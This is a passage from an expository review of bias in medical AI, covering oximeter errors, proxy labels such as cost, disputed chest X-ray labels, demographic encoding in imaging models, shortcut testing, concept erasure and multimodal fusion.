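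These were cheap devices used on very ill patients, and Martin and colleagues did not evaluate the hospital oximeters attached to the same patients. An earlier American study, summarised in the teaching case *The Silent Saboteur*, found a similar problem. In that study, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had oxygen below 88% despite an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%.

Such an error can affect a model based on hospital records in several ways. Suppose two patients both have a true oxygen level of 91%, but the oximeter shows 93% for the one with darker skin and 91% for the other. Software that sorts readings into ranges, as in the Michigan model, may put them in different ranges. The model has learned the average risk of patients with a reading of 93%, most of whom have light skin and a true level near 93%, so it underestimates the risk for the patient with darker skin. A doctor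 who sees 93% may also decide against an arterial blood test, and the record then lacks the measurement that would have revealed the error.

The difference is large enough for a model to detect. In *Bias in vital signs?*, models predicted patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. They reached an AUROC of 0.72 with oximeter readings but only 0.60 with oxygen values from an arterial line. Measurement frequency was a weak predictor (0.57), perhaps because staff take vital signs routinely.

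A measurement error can also become a label error. Sleep laboratories often use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, for Black participants, oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer of the events visible in airflow measurements than it did for White participants. A model trained on these severity scores would learn the undercount, and an audit that treated the same scores as correct could not detect it.

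Device regulators have been slow to address the problem. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, testing oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. According to Sleep Review, a later analysis found that only 25% of the public summaries for devices cleared since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. In January 2025 the FDA proposed new testing and labelling recommendations in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which is also non-binding. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA asks makers of devices already on the market to check them for unequal performance, but that the draft excludes "general wellness" oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

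An overall accuracy figure can also hide differences between skin tones. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an accuracy of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This is a root mean square error, which combines the average error with the scatter around it and does not show whether readings are too high or too low. Suppose a device reads, on average, one point too high on dark skin and one point too low on light skin, with a scatter of 1.25 points in both cases. Its root mean square error is √(1² + 1.25²), or about 1.6, for both groups, despite the two-point difference between them. The Philips sensor may have no such difference, but this figure alone cannot rule it out.

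### Cost as a stand-in for need

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, and developers often choose one because it is easy to obtain. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much this choice can matter in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for care-management programmes, which provide extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the system prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

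The team obtained the scores, inputs and later outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital, all insured. The algorithm did not use race, yet at the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. These measurements matter because, unlike a count of diagnoses, they do not depend on a doctor having recognised the disease.

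The algorithm's label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Judged by calibration for cost, it was close to fair, because it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, to distrust of the health system and to how doctors treat Black patients. Because of this difference in spending, an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' need for care.

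To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance. To get a better idea of what a developer could achieve, the team also trained three new algorithms without race, changing only the label.

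| Label used for training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new group accounted for less of the spending but more of the illness, and illness is arguably what such a programme should target.

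Doctors had done little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index of cost and health, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

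### The dispute over chest X-ray labels

In medical imaging, the label usually comes from a doctor's report, so it can contain the doctor's mistakes. This possibility is central to the dispute over *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), in which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on the MIMIC, CheXpert and NIH collections, separately and together, using 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They then compared underdiagnosis rates for the "no finding" label across patient groups.

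The gaps mentioned earlier, such as the higher rate of missed abnormalities for women, appeared in the MIMIC data. The rate was often higher still for people in two of the affected groups, such as Hispanic women. In the NIH data, the rate was highest for men and for patients over 80, though the figure for the over-80s was based on only 37 "no finding" images. Groups with more missed abnormalities also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the models selectively underdiagnosed these groups, since random noise would have raised both error rates.

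Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that other causes could produce the same pattern. One is that disease prevalence differs between groups. Among women under 40 in the CheXpert data, "no finding" applied to 15% of White, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black patients, compared with 7% to 9% among older women. A model with a single threshold will tend to miss more disease in the groups where that label is more common. Another possible cause is that doctors overlook more disease in some groups, so some of the labels are wrong.

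A hypothetical example shows why the data cannot separate these explanations. Each group has 100 X-rays that look equally ambiguous, and the model can distinguish the groups by other features of the images. It outputs "no finding" for a group's ambiguous images when more than half of them have that label.

| | Group A | Group B, if disease is rarer | Group B, if doctors miss disease |
|---|---|---|---|
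| Patients who are ill | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Labeled abnormal | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Labeled "no finding" | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model's output for all 100 | Abnormal | No finding | No finding |
| Missed patients according to the labels | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Missed patients in reality | 0 | 40 | 60 |

An auditor sees 40 missed patients in group B in both cases. If the disease is rarer in group B, a different threshold can correct the gap. If doctors missed 20 ill patients, the threshold would still be based on wrong labels. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that relabelling the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

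The same errors can also hide a gap, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. A model that reproduced all the doctors' omissions would appear perfect, while one that found the overlooked disease would appear to raise false alarms in the group that doctors had underdiagnosed. The labels had a further weakness, because software had extracted them from written reports. When checked against radiologists, the software's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was only 0.76 for "no finding" in CheXpert. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second critical reply.

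Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already warned that their labels might be biased and that nobody had tested the extraction software in different patient groups. According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, they accepted several of the criticisms in their reply, including the one about prevalence, but maintained that developers must address bias in the datasets before clinical use. In their original paper, they also argued that unequal underdiagnosis harms patients even if prevalence causes it. This is a strong argument for correcting the gap, but it does not establish that the models amplified doctors' bias. To establish that, researchers would need labels more reliable than the original reports.

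Jones and Glocker later tested the effect of label errors by adding them deliberately. For 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, they changed 25% of the positive labels in one group to negative, trained disease classifiers on the altered data and tested them on the original labels. Accuracy fell significantly only where a separate classifier could identify the patient's group with an AUROC above 0.9, as with sex in chest X-rays (0.98 or higher). Where groups were harder to tell apart, as with sex in images of the retina (0.64), the model could not learn a separate rule for the mislabeled group, and the correct labels from the other group largely made up for the errors.

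Better extraction of labels from reports can narrow the gap in false positive rate between Black and White patients. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (2025) used 243,331 X-rays from MIMIC and compared the labels that older rule-based software and a large language model extracted from the same reports.

| Model | Gap with rule-based labels | Gap with language-model labels | Reduction |
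|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised network | 0.071 | 0.054 | 24% |
| RadDino encoder | 0.085 | 0.068 | 19% |
| Google's CXR Foundation encoder | 0.066 | 0.054 | 18% |

Gaps by sex fell by 26% on average, and gaps by age by 35% to 46%. Most of the race gap remained. Khosravi and colleagues suggest that the new labels contain fewer extraction errors. If they also used the new labels for testing, part of the improvement may reflect more accurate measurement of the gaps rather than a fairer model. A language model also cannot recover disease that the radiologist never mentioned in the report.

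### What clinicians write

Clinical notes contain judgements as well as findings, and clinicians do not describe all patients the same way. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 admission notes on 18,459 patients at an American academic hospital for negative descriptions such as "resistant" or "noncompliant". After they adjusted for health and social characteristics, the odds of having at least one such description in the notes were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients.

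The study could not establish whether each description was deserved. A patient who skips a drug because she cannot afford it may well be described as "noncompliant", which is narrowly accurate but omits the reason. A model uses such a word as a feature that may predict the outcome. If noncompliant patients in the training data returned to hospital more often, the model will raise the predicted risk for anyone with that word in their notes, including patients whom a doctor described unfairly.

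In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested whether language models learn such patterns. They trained a model on hospital notes from an earlier release of MIMIC, then had it fill in blanks in sentences from real notes, changing the patient's group each time. The words it predicted varied with the group. The team also used the model's embeddings for more than 50 clinical prediction tasks and found significant performance gaps, which often favoured the majority group by sex, language, ethnicity or insurance. Biased wording may not explain all of these gaps, because the groups also differed in size and in how common each condition was.

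Notes can affect a model even when it isn't trained on them directly. Chest X-ray labels come from written reports, so unclear wording can lead to a wrong label. Jones and Glocker describe a case where a language model extracts labels less accurately from reports in one language than in another, so the labels differ in quality even if the patients' doctors were equally careful. Developers also use language models to shorten long notes before training, and Mehda and colleagues report that inadequate summaries disproportionately affect minority patients.

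### When one group gets fewer tests

Unequal care can distort a model even if every recorded label is correct. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, have a disease. A perfectly accurate test exists, but doctors order it less often for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 200 | 100 |
| Ill people among those tested | 80 | 40 |
| People not tested | 800 | 900 |
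| Ill people among those not tested | 20 | 60 |

The test is positive for 40% of tested people in both groups, so the results don't reveal a problem. If developers count everyone without a positive test as healthy, the disease appears to affect 8% of group A and 4% of group B. A model calibrated to these records would predict an average risk for group B that is half that of group A, although the true risk is the same.

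Leaving out untested people avoids these false labels but can hide a difference in sensitivity between groups. Suppose each group has 100 ill people, of whom 80 were tested in group A and 40 in group B. If a model flags 72 of those tested in group A and 36 in group B, an audit of tested people finds a sensitivity of 90% in both groups. If the model flags none of the untested ill people, its true sensitivity is 72% in group A and 36% in group B. If it flags all of them, the figures are 92% and 96%. The same audit result could therefore occur with a large gap against group B or a small one in its favour.

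The effect of missing tests on a model depends on why people went untested. If doctors tested members of one group only when they had obvious symptoms, the training data will contain few mild cases from that group, and the model will probably miss more of them. If the reason was unrelated to illness, such as a broken scanner, the tested patients may represent the untested ones well. Researchers often can't tell which reason applies from the records alone, because doctors rarely note why they did not order a test.

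This problem also limits the remedy in the Obermeyer study. A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it includes only diagnosed conditions. The Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite having more recorded illnesses, so doctors may have missed more of their conditions, and the count could still understate their need.

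The most direct check is to test a random sample of the people whom doctors did not test. In the example, testing 400 of them in each group would find about 10 who are ill in group A and 27 in group B. Such a study costs money and exposes people to tests that their doctors saw no reason to order, which is easier to justify for a blood test than for a CT scan. A cheaper option is to follow the untested patients and count later diagnoses, but a group with less access to care may also wait longer for a diagnosis.

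## When a model can tell a patient's race, sex or insurance

In the experiment by Jones and Glocker, wrong labels for one group did significant damage only where a classifier could easily tell that group from the others. Most imaging models are not given a patient's race, sex or insurance, but the image may reveal these attributes. Demographic encoding means that a model's embedding contains enough information to predict such an attribute, whether or not the model uses that information to predict disease.

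A hypothetical model turns each X-ray into an embedding of two numbers. The first measures how cloudy the lungs look, from 0 to 1. The second is a race marker, which is 1 for every Black patient and 0 for every White patient. The model uses only the cloudiness number as its pneumonia score. Anyone who sees the embeddings can tell each patient's race without error, yet a Black patient and a White patient with equally cloudy lungs get the same score.

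Now suppose the final layer also subtracts 0.2 from the score whenever the race marker is 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the model now misses ill Black patients whose cloudiness is between 0.5 and 0.7. The embeddings are the same as before, so race is just as easy to read from them, and only the outputs distinguish the harmful model from the harmless one.

### How a probe works

Researchers measure how well a model's embeddings encode an attribute such as race with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the embeddings. They take a model that already detects disease, remove its final layer and freeze the rest. They run X-rays through it, train the probe on the resulting embeddings and the patients' recorded race, and test the probe on new patients. An AUROC near 0.5 means the probe predicts race about as well as chance.

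*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) probed a DenseNet-121 network trained to detect disease in MIMIC X-rays. The probe identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86. It reached 0.83 on a second network, trained to recognise individual patients across X-rays. Neither network had learned from race labels.

Encoders store much information that a given task does not need, so a high probe score does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested DINOv2, an encoder built for general images. A probe trained on its embeddings of Stanford chest X-rays predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.98 and race with an AUROC of 0.76. DINOv2 was not trained to recognize lung diseases, so it can't have learned race as a shortcut for recognizing them.

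A low score can mislead too, because the usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds the results, so it misses more complicated patterns. A probe for race may also respond to something else that differs between the groups in the data, such as age.

### Race in X-rays and other scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race directly from medical images, which radiologists generally consider impossible (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, the published version of *Reading Race*). On chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, the networks reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 for Asian, Black and White patients. They reached 0.91 to 0.98 at hospitals that had not supplied their training data. Networks could also predict race, somewhat less accurately, from chest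 CT scans (0.87 to 0.96), X-rays of the neck (0.91) and hand (0.87), and mammograms (0.81).

The team then tested whether something more familiar could explain the result.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnostic labels alone | 0.61 at most |
| Disease | Use only X-rays labeled "no finding" | 0.91 to 0.95 |
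| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the image | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these two alone, for mammograms | 0.61 |
| Several at once | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 at most |

None of the familiar attributes predicted race nearly as well as the networks did. The networks also lost little accuracy when they had only X-rays labeled "no finding", or images without the brightest parts. However, a network that Gichoya and colleagues trained on data with an equal distribution of disease scored only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the labels suggest, although such matching usually leaves fewer training images, which could also lower the score.

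The team could not trace the signal to any one part of the image. Blanking out any one of nine squares made little difference to how well the networks recognised race, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole X-ray. The networks still recognised race after a filter had removed so much of the image that the team's radiologists could not tell it was an X-ray.

Some other results are much weaker. Gichoya and colleagues say that the Michigan team's *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reported an AUROC of only 0.66 for predicting race in a set of 1,296 X-rays. They suggest that using a network already trained on other hospitals' data may explain the difference.

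In heart ultrasound, models may predict race largely from other attributes, such as age and sex. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on Stanford videos and tested it at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. It predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.85 but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. The team then varied how strongly age or sex was correlated with race in the training data. In one set, for example, 80% of White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. Across these sets, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. A network that recognises sex can evidently appear to recognise race if the two are correlated in its data. This is unlikely to explain the results for chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and body size together predicted race poorly.

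### Insurance in normal X-rays

Networks can predict a patient's insurance from chest X-rays to some extent, even though insurance is not an anatomical trait. In a 2020 paper, the Michigan team reported an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting Medicaid coverage. The network relied on joints and the edges of bones, so the team suspected that it was actually estimating age.

Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained three types of network to distinguish patients with private insurance from those with public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare). To try to exclude age and disease as cues, they used only patients under 65, the age at which Medicare usually starts, and only frontal X-rays labeled "no finding" without visible medical devices. This left 36,255 images from MIMIC and 6,261 from CheXpert.

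The best network reached an AUROC of 0.70 on MIMIC and 0.68 on CheXpert, and the weakest reached 0.62 and 0.61. When the team assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, the level expected by chance. An AUROC of 0.70 is far too low to determine one person's insurance, but the signal could still shift predictions across thousands of patients.

Age, sex and race do not seem to account for the result. The best of five methods that used only these three attributes reached 0.59. The best network also kept most of its performance when Chen and colleagues trained it only on White patients (0.70 on MIMIC and 0.65 on CheXpert). These checks are not conclusive, because the team sorted age into three broad bands and an X-ray may reveal age more precisely. Medicare also covers some people under 65, mainly because of long-term disability, so the publicly insured patients may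 have been less healthy in ways that the "no finding" label does not capture.

### What might carry the signal

One possible explanation is that the signal comes from the body. Chen and colleagues suggest that nutrition, chronic stress and access to care leave faint traces in bone, soft tissue and blood vessels. If so, the signal would appear wherever the patient has an X-ray.

The signal may instead come from how staff take the image. They usually take X-rays with the patient standing and the beam entering through the back (a posteroanterior view). If the patient is too ill to stand, they often take the X-ray at the bedside, with the beam entering through the chest (an anteroposterior view). If 60% of one group's X-rays and 40% of another's were anteroposterior, a network that detected only the view would identify the group with an AUROC of 0.60, without any information about the body. Chen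 and colleagues included both views, so the view could explain part of their result.

Machine settings and image processing can differ in the same way. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) links such settings to race. Lotter used this link to narrow a gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each view, work that Lotfinia and colleagues cite. Settings are unlikely to fully explain how models recognize race, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks still performed well on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and they worked at hospitals with other routines. For insurance, Chen and colleagues point out that their best result came from a single hospital. But one hospital can have many machines, and emergency patients may be imaged on different ones from patients with appointments.

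### From encoding to a gap

If a model encodes race and works worse for Black patients, it is tempting to conclude that race is the reason. Gichoya and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they write that models "appear to make use of this capability", although their study did not establish any new gaps in performance. The argument has three premises:

1. The model's embedding contains information about race.
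2. The disease prediction depends on that information.
3. This dependence causes the gap, so the gap would shrink without it.

Chest X-ray embeddings almost certainly contain information about race, though the amount varies. Askari and Golnari tested three encoders, and a linear probe predicted race from their embeddings with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.78, well below the 0.97 of networks trained to predict race.

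A model can tell a patient's race without its disease prediction depending on it, as the two-number model shows. Dependence is more plausible if race affects the features that the prediction relies on. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes a large chest X-ray model in which disease-related features differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients. These differences could also arise because the groups differ in age or in how ill they are.

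The causal premise, that the model's use of race produces the gap, is the hardest to establish because the same gap can arise when a model doesn't use race. Suppose the two-number model ignores the race marker, but staff X-ray Black patients with settings that make their lungs look 0.2 less cloudy. The model will miss the same patients as the one that subtracts 0.2 for race.

Some evidence suggests that causes of this kind matter. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Glocker and colleagues (2023) examined a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC and CheXpert X-rays and found similar ROC curves for all races but different error rates at the shared threshold. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients to even out race, age and disease prevalence, some of these differences shrank, so part of the gap came from who was in the test set. In Lotfinia and colleagues' own data, even with a random encoder,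 racial groups differed in false positive rate but not significantly in AUROC. This makes it less likely that the gap depends on what an encoder learns about race, although a random encoder's embedding may also contain information about race.

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence for this argument. The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC X-rays, varying the disease, the attribute, the training method and the settings, and compared each model's probe score with its gap in underdiagnosis. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung. These correlations do not prove that one causes the other, because a change in training method can affect encoding and error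 rates separately.

### Shortcut testing

A better test changes the encoding on purpose and checks whether the gap changes with it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, do this with multitask training, in which one encoder serves two predictions at once:

1. Attach two final layers to the encoder, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts the attribute, such as age.
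2. Choose how strongly the age prediction influences the encoder. With a positive setting, training makes age easier to read from the embedding. With a negative setting, it makes age harder to read. At zero, the result is an ordinary disease model.
3. Train many models across the range of settings. The team used 25 settings with five repeats each, or 125 models.
4. For each model, measure the encoding with a probe, the accuracy of the disease prediction, and how much the error rates vary with the attribute.
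5. Check whether error rates become more unequal as encoding becomes stronger. If they do, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes performance less equal without considerably improving it. They chose this definition because age is a risk factor for many diseases, so using it is not always an error.

In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more unequal error rates.

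| Prediction and attribute | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age | NIH X-rays | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age | NIH X-rays, with ill patients 11 years older on average | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age | NIH X-rays, with ages balanced | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart, race | CheXpert X-rays | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | Skin images | 0.18 (not significant) |

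The test behaved as it should on the NIH data, where the team had strengthened or removed the link between age and disease. The results also showed that one can tell little about a model's fairness just from the fact that it encodes age. Among models from which a probe could estimate age to within about nine years, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data, compared with 47% for those trained on the biased data.

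For detecting an enlarged heart, the results support the argument that encoding race leads to performance gaps between racial groups. Models that encoded race more strongly had more unequal error rates. Some models with weaker encoding were fairer than the original and equally accurate, so the stronger encoding did not improve the predictions.

The acne model appears to be a counterexample. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the embedding encoded age strongly, and the model missed acne more often in older patients. But making age easier or harder to read from the embedding did not reliably change this gap. However, the acne correlation (0.18) is not much smaller than the one in the unaltered NIH X-ray data (0.22), which Brown and colleagues count as a shortcut because it was statistically significant.

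### Corrections that fail at other hospitals

If a model relies on a shortcut, developers can try to train it differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Some give more weight to small or poorly served groups, and others penalise the encoder when a second network can predict the attribute from its embeddings. Several worked well at the hospital that supplied the training data. With ordinary training, a model for detecting an enlarged heart had a miss rate that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUROC.

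For "no finding", the correction involved trade-offs. Models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, as expected from the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, and lower average precision.

The team then tested the MIMIC models on X-rays from other hospitals. A model's overall AUROC at the Boston hospital predicted its AUROC elsewhere, but its fairness there often did not predict its fairness elsewhere. For five of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other hospitals. For another three, the correlation was positive but weak.

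One "no finding" model went in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, it missed illness in women and men about equally often. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, creating a significant gap of 3.2 points that no check at Stanford would have revealed.

A hospital that buys a model usually can't test every candidate on its own patients first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, more so than models chosen for their fairness at the original one. This is probably because the link between a disease and a trait such as race depends on local patients and local care, so a model that relies on that link makes new errors where it differs. Weak demographic encoding therefore seems to be a useful criterion when local data are unavailable,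 though it does not guarantee fairness.

*Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that altering the images can also help. It describes a method that disguises demographic information in chest X-rays and brain scans during training and testing, and aims to reduce gaps between groups while improving disease detection.

### Linear concept erasure

Developers can also leave the encoder alone and edit its embeddings. Linear concept erasure alters them so that a linear probe can no longer read the attribute. A widely used method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. For two groups, it works as follows:

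1. Rescale the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and the numbers no longer correlate with one another.
2. Compute the average embedding of each group and find the direction in which the two averages differ.
3. Move every patient to the overall average along that direction, and leave all other directions unchanged.
4. Undo the rescaling.

In the two-number model, suppose the groups are equally large and both have an average cloudiness of 0.4, so their averages differ only in the race marker. Erasure sets the marker to 0.5 for everyone and leaves cloudiness unchanged. Because the groups now have the same average embedding, any linear probe gives them the same average score and can predict race no better than by giving every patient the same answer.

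A nonlinear probe may still identify a patient's group after LEACE. Suppose one number in the embedding is always 0 in one group and either −1 or 1, equally often, in the other. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but checking whether the number is 0 identifies every patient's group.

Erasure can also remove information about disease. Suppose pneumonia is more common among the Black patients, so their average cloudiness is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the White patients. To make the averages equal, LEACE lowers every Black patient's cloudiness by 0.05 and raises every White patient's by 0.05, which removes part of a real difference in illness along with the race marker.

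Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to sex, race and age together, using Stanford X-rays and two medical encoders, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They trained small nonlinear disease classifiers on the embeddings before and after erasure and compared underdiagnosis rates for "no finding". They measured the gaps for younger patients against patients aged 60 to 80, the largest age group.

| Gap in underdiagnosis rate | BiomedCLIP, before and after | RAD-DINO, before and after |
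|---|---|---|
| Patients under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| Patients aged 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Black compared with White patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

With BiomedCLIP, the original classifier called abnormal X-rays healthy more often in patients under 40 than in those aged 60 to 80, a gap of about 17 per 100 abnormal X-rays. After erasure, the gap was about 5 per 100 (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 7.3 to 15.3), and AUROC fell by about 0.02. The race gap also shrank, but this could be due to chance. For patients over 80, the gap reversed, from 2.7 per 100 in their favour to 3.5 per 100 against them.

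RAD-DINO probably improved less because its embeddings retained more information about age. After erasure, a nonlinear probe could still predict age group with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for BiomedCLIP. The disease classifiers were also nonlinear, so they could have used the remaining information too. Erasure barely reduced the probe's ability to predict sex, with an AUROC of 0.99 for RAD-DINO afterward. This partly supports the warning by Gichoya and colleagues that it might be impossible to make imaging models "colorblind" because the signal for race is so hard to isolate.

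The experiment has other limits. The confidence interval comes from only three training runs. Askari and Golnari also fitted the erasure on all patients, including those in the test set, which a hospital could not do for future patients. The gaps had a different pattern in the NIH data. The erasure did not improve privacy, which the team measured on the same models.

The age result also has two possible interpretations. Young patients are more likely to have a normal X-ray, so age is useful evidence for estimating risk. Erasing age stops the model from lowering its risk estimates for ill patients because they are young, but it may also make the estimates less accurate for young patients as a whole. Askari and Golnari did not measure calibration, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost, if any.

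### When the signal is medically useful

A demographic signal is useful when it changes the probability of disease for patients whose images look the same. Suppose a certain shadow is four times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, and that 20% of older patients but only 2% of younger ones have the disease. An older patient with the shadow then has a 50% risk, and a younger one has a risk of about 8%. If the two age groups are equally large and the model can't use age, it has to estimate 33% for both patients. At a threshold of 40%, removing age to make the model fairer would harm older patients, the group with more disease, because the model would miss every older patient whose only sign of disease is the shadow.

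Brown and colleagues give examples where ignoring an attribute could make a model worse. Breast cancer is far more common in women, melanoma in people with lighter skin, and keloid scars in people with darker skin. Even then, a model can rely too heavily on the attribute and miss unusual cases, such as a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned patient with melanoma.

Shortcut testing can help decide whether a signal is worth keeping, because it shows how accuracy changes as the model encodes the signal less strongly. If accuracy does not fall and the gap between groups narrows, as with race and an enlarged heart, there is little reason to keep the signal. If accuracy or calibration falls for the group that the change is meant to help, removing the signal does harm.

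A test at one hospital can be misleading, because local patterns of care can make an attribute predictive there but not elsewhere. Age affects the risk of many diseases everywhere, but the link between insurance and disease depends on who qualifies for public insurance and how soon those patients get care. A model that uses this link is more likely to fail when either changes.

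## How combining several kinds of data changes the gaps

When a model makes more mistakes for one group, adding a second modality can correct those mistakes or repeat them. The outcome depends on how the model combines the modalities and on which patients have data for each, because many lack a scan or a test.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia (p) from a scan (x₁) and a record (x₂). In *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models*, Muneer, Waqas and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of fusion by when it takes place.

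| Type | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Early | p = f(x₁, x₂) | Place the inputs side by side and train one model on all of them |
| Intermediate | p = f(g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂)) | Turn each input into an embedding with its own encoder, join the embeddings and train a final model on them |
| Late (weighted) | p = w × f₁(x₁) + (1 − w) × f₂(x₂) | Train a separate model for each input and average their predictions, with a weight w between 0 and 1 |

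By these definitions, the Michigan model uses intermediate fusion, although Yin and colleagues call the same design late fusion.

Weighted late fusion passes on a model's bias in proportion to that model's weight. Suppose the record model scores ill patients in group B 0.2 lower than equally ill patients in group A, perhaps because an oximeter misreads darker skin, while the scan model scores both groups alike. If the scan model has weight w and the record model has weight 1 − w, the fused score for group B is too low by 0.2 × (1 − w). Equal weights reduce the shortfall to 0.1, but if the scan model's weight is only 0.1, the shortfall is still 0.18.

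Averaging two models' scores can't make the shortfall larger than it is in the worse model, but it can widen the gap in sensitivity if both models share the bias. Suppose the scores of ill patients follow a bell curve in each modality, centred one standard deviation above the threshold in group A and exactly on the threshold in group B. Either modality alone flags 84% of ill patients in group A and 50% in group B. If the random errors in the two modalities are independent, averaging the scores reduces their scatter by about 30%. Sensitivity rises to 92% in group A but stays at 50% in group B, where half of the ill patients still score below the threshold, so the gap grows from 34 to 42 percentage points.

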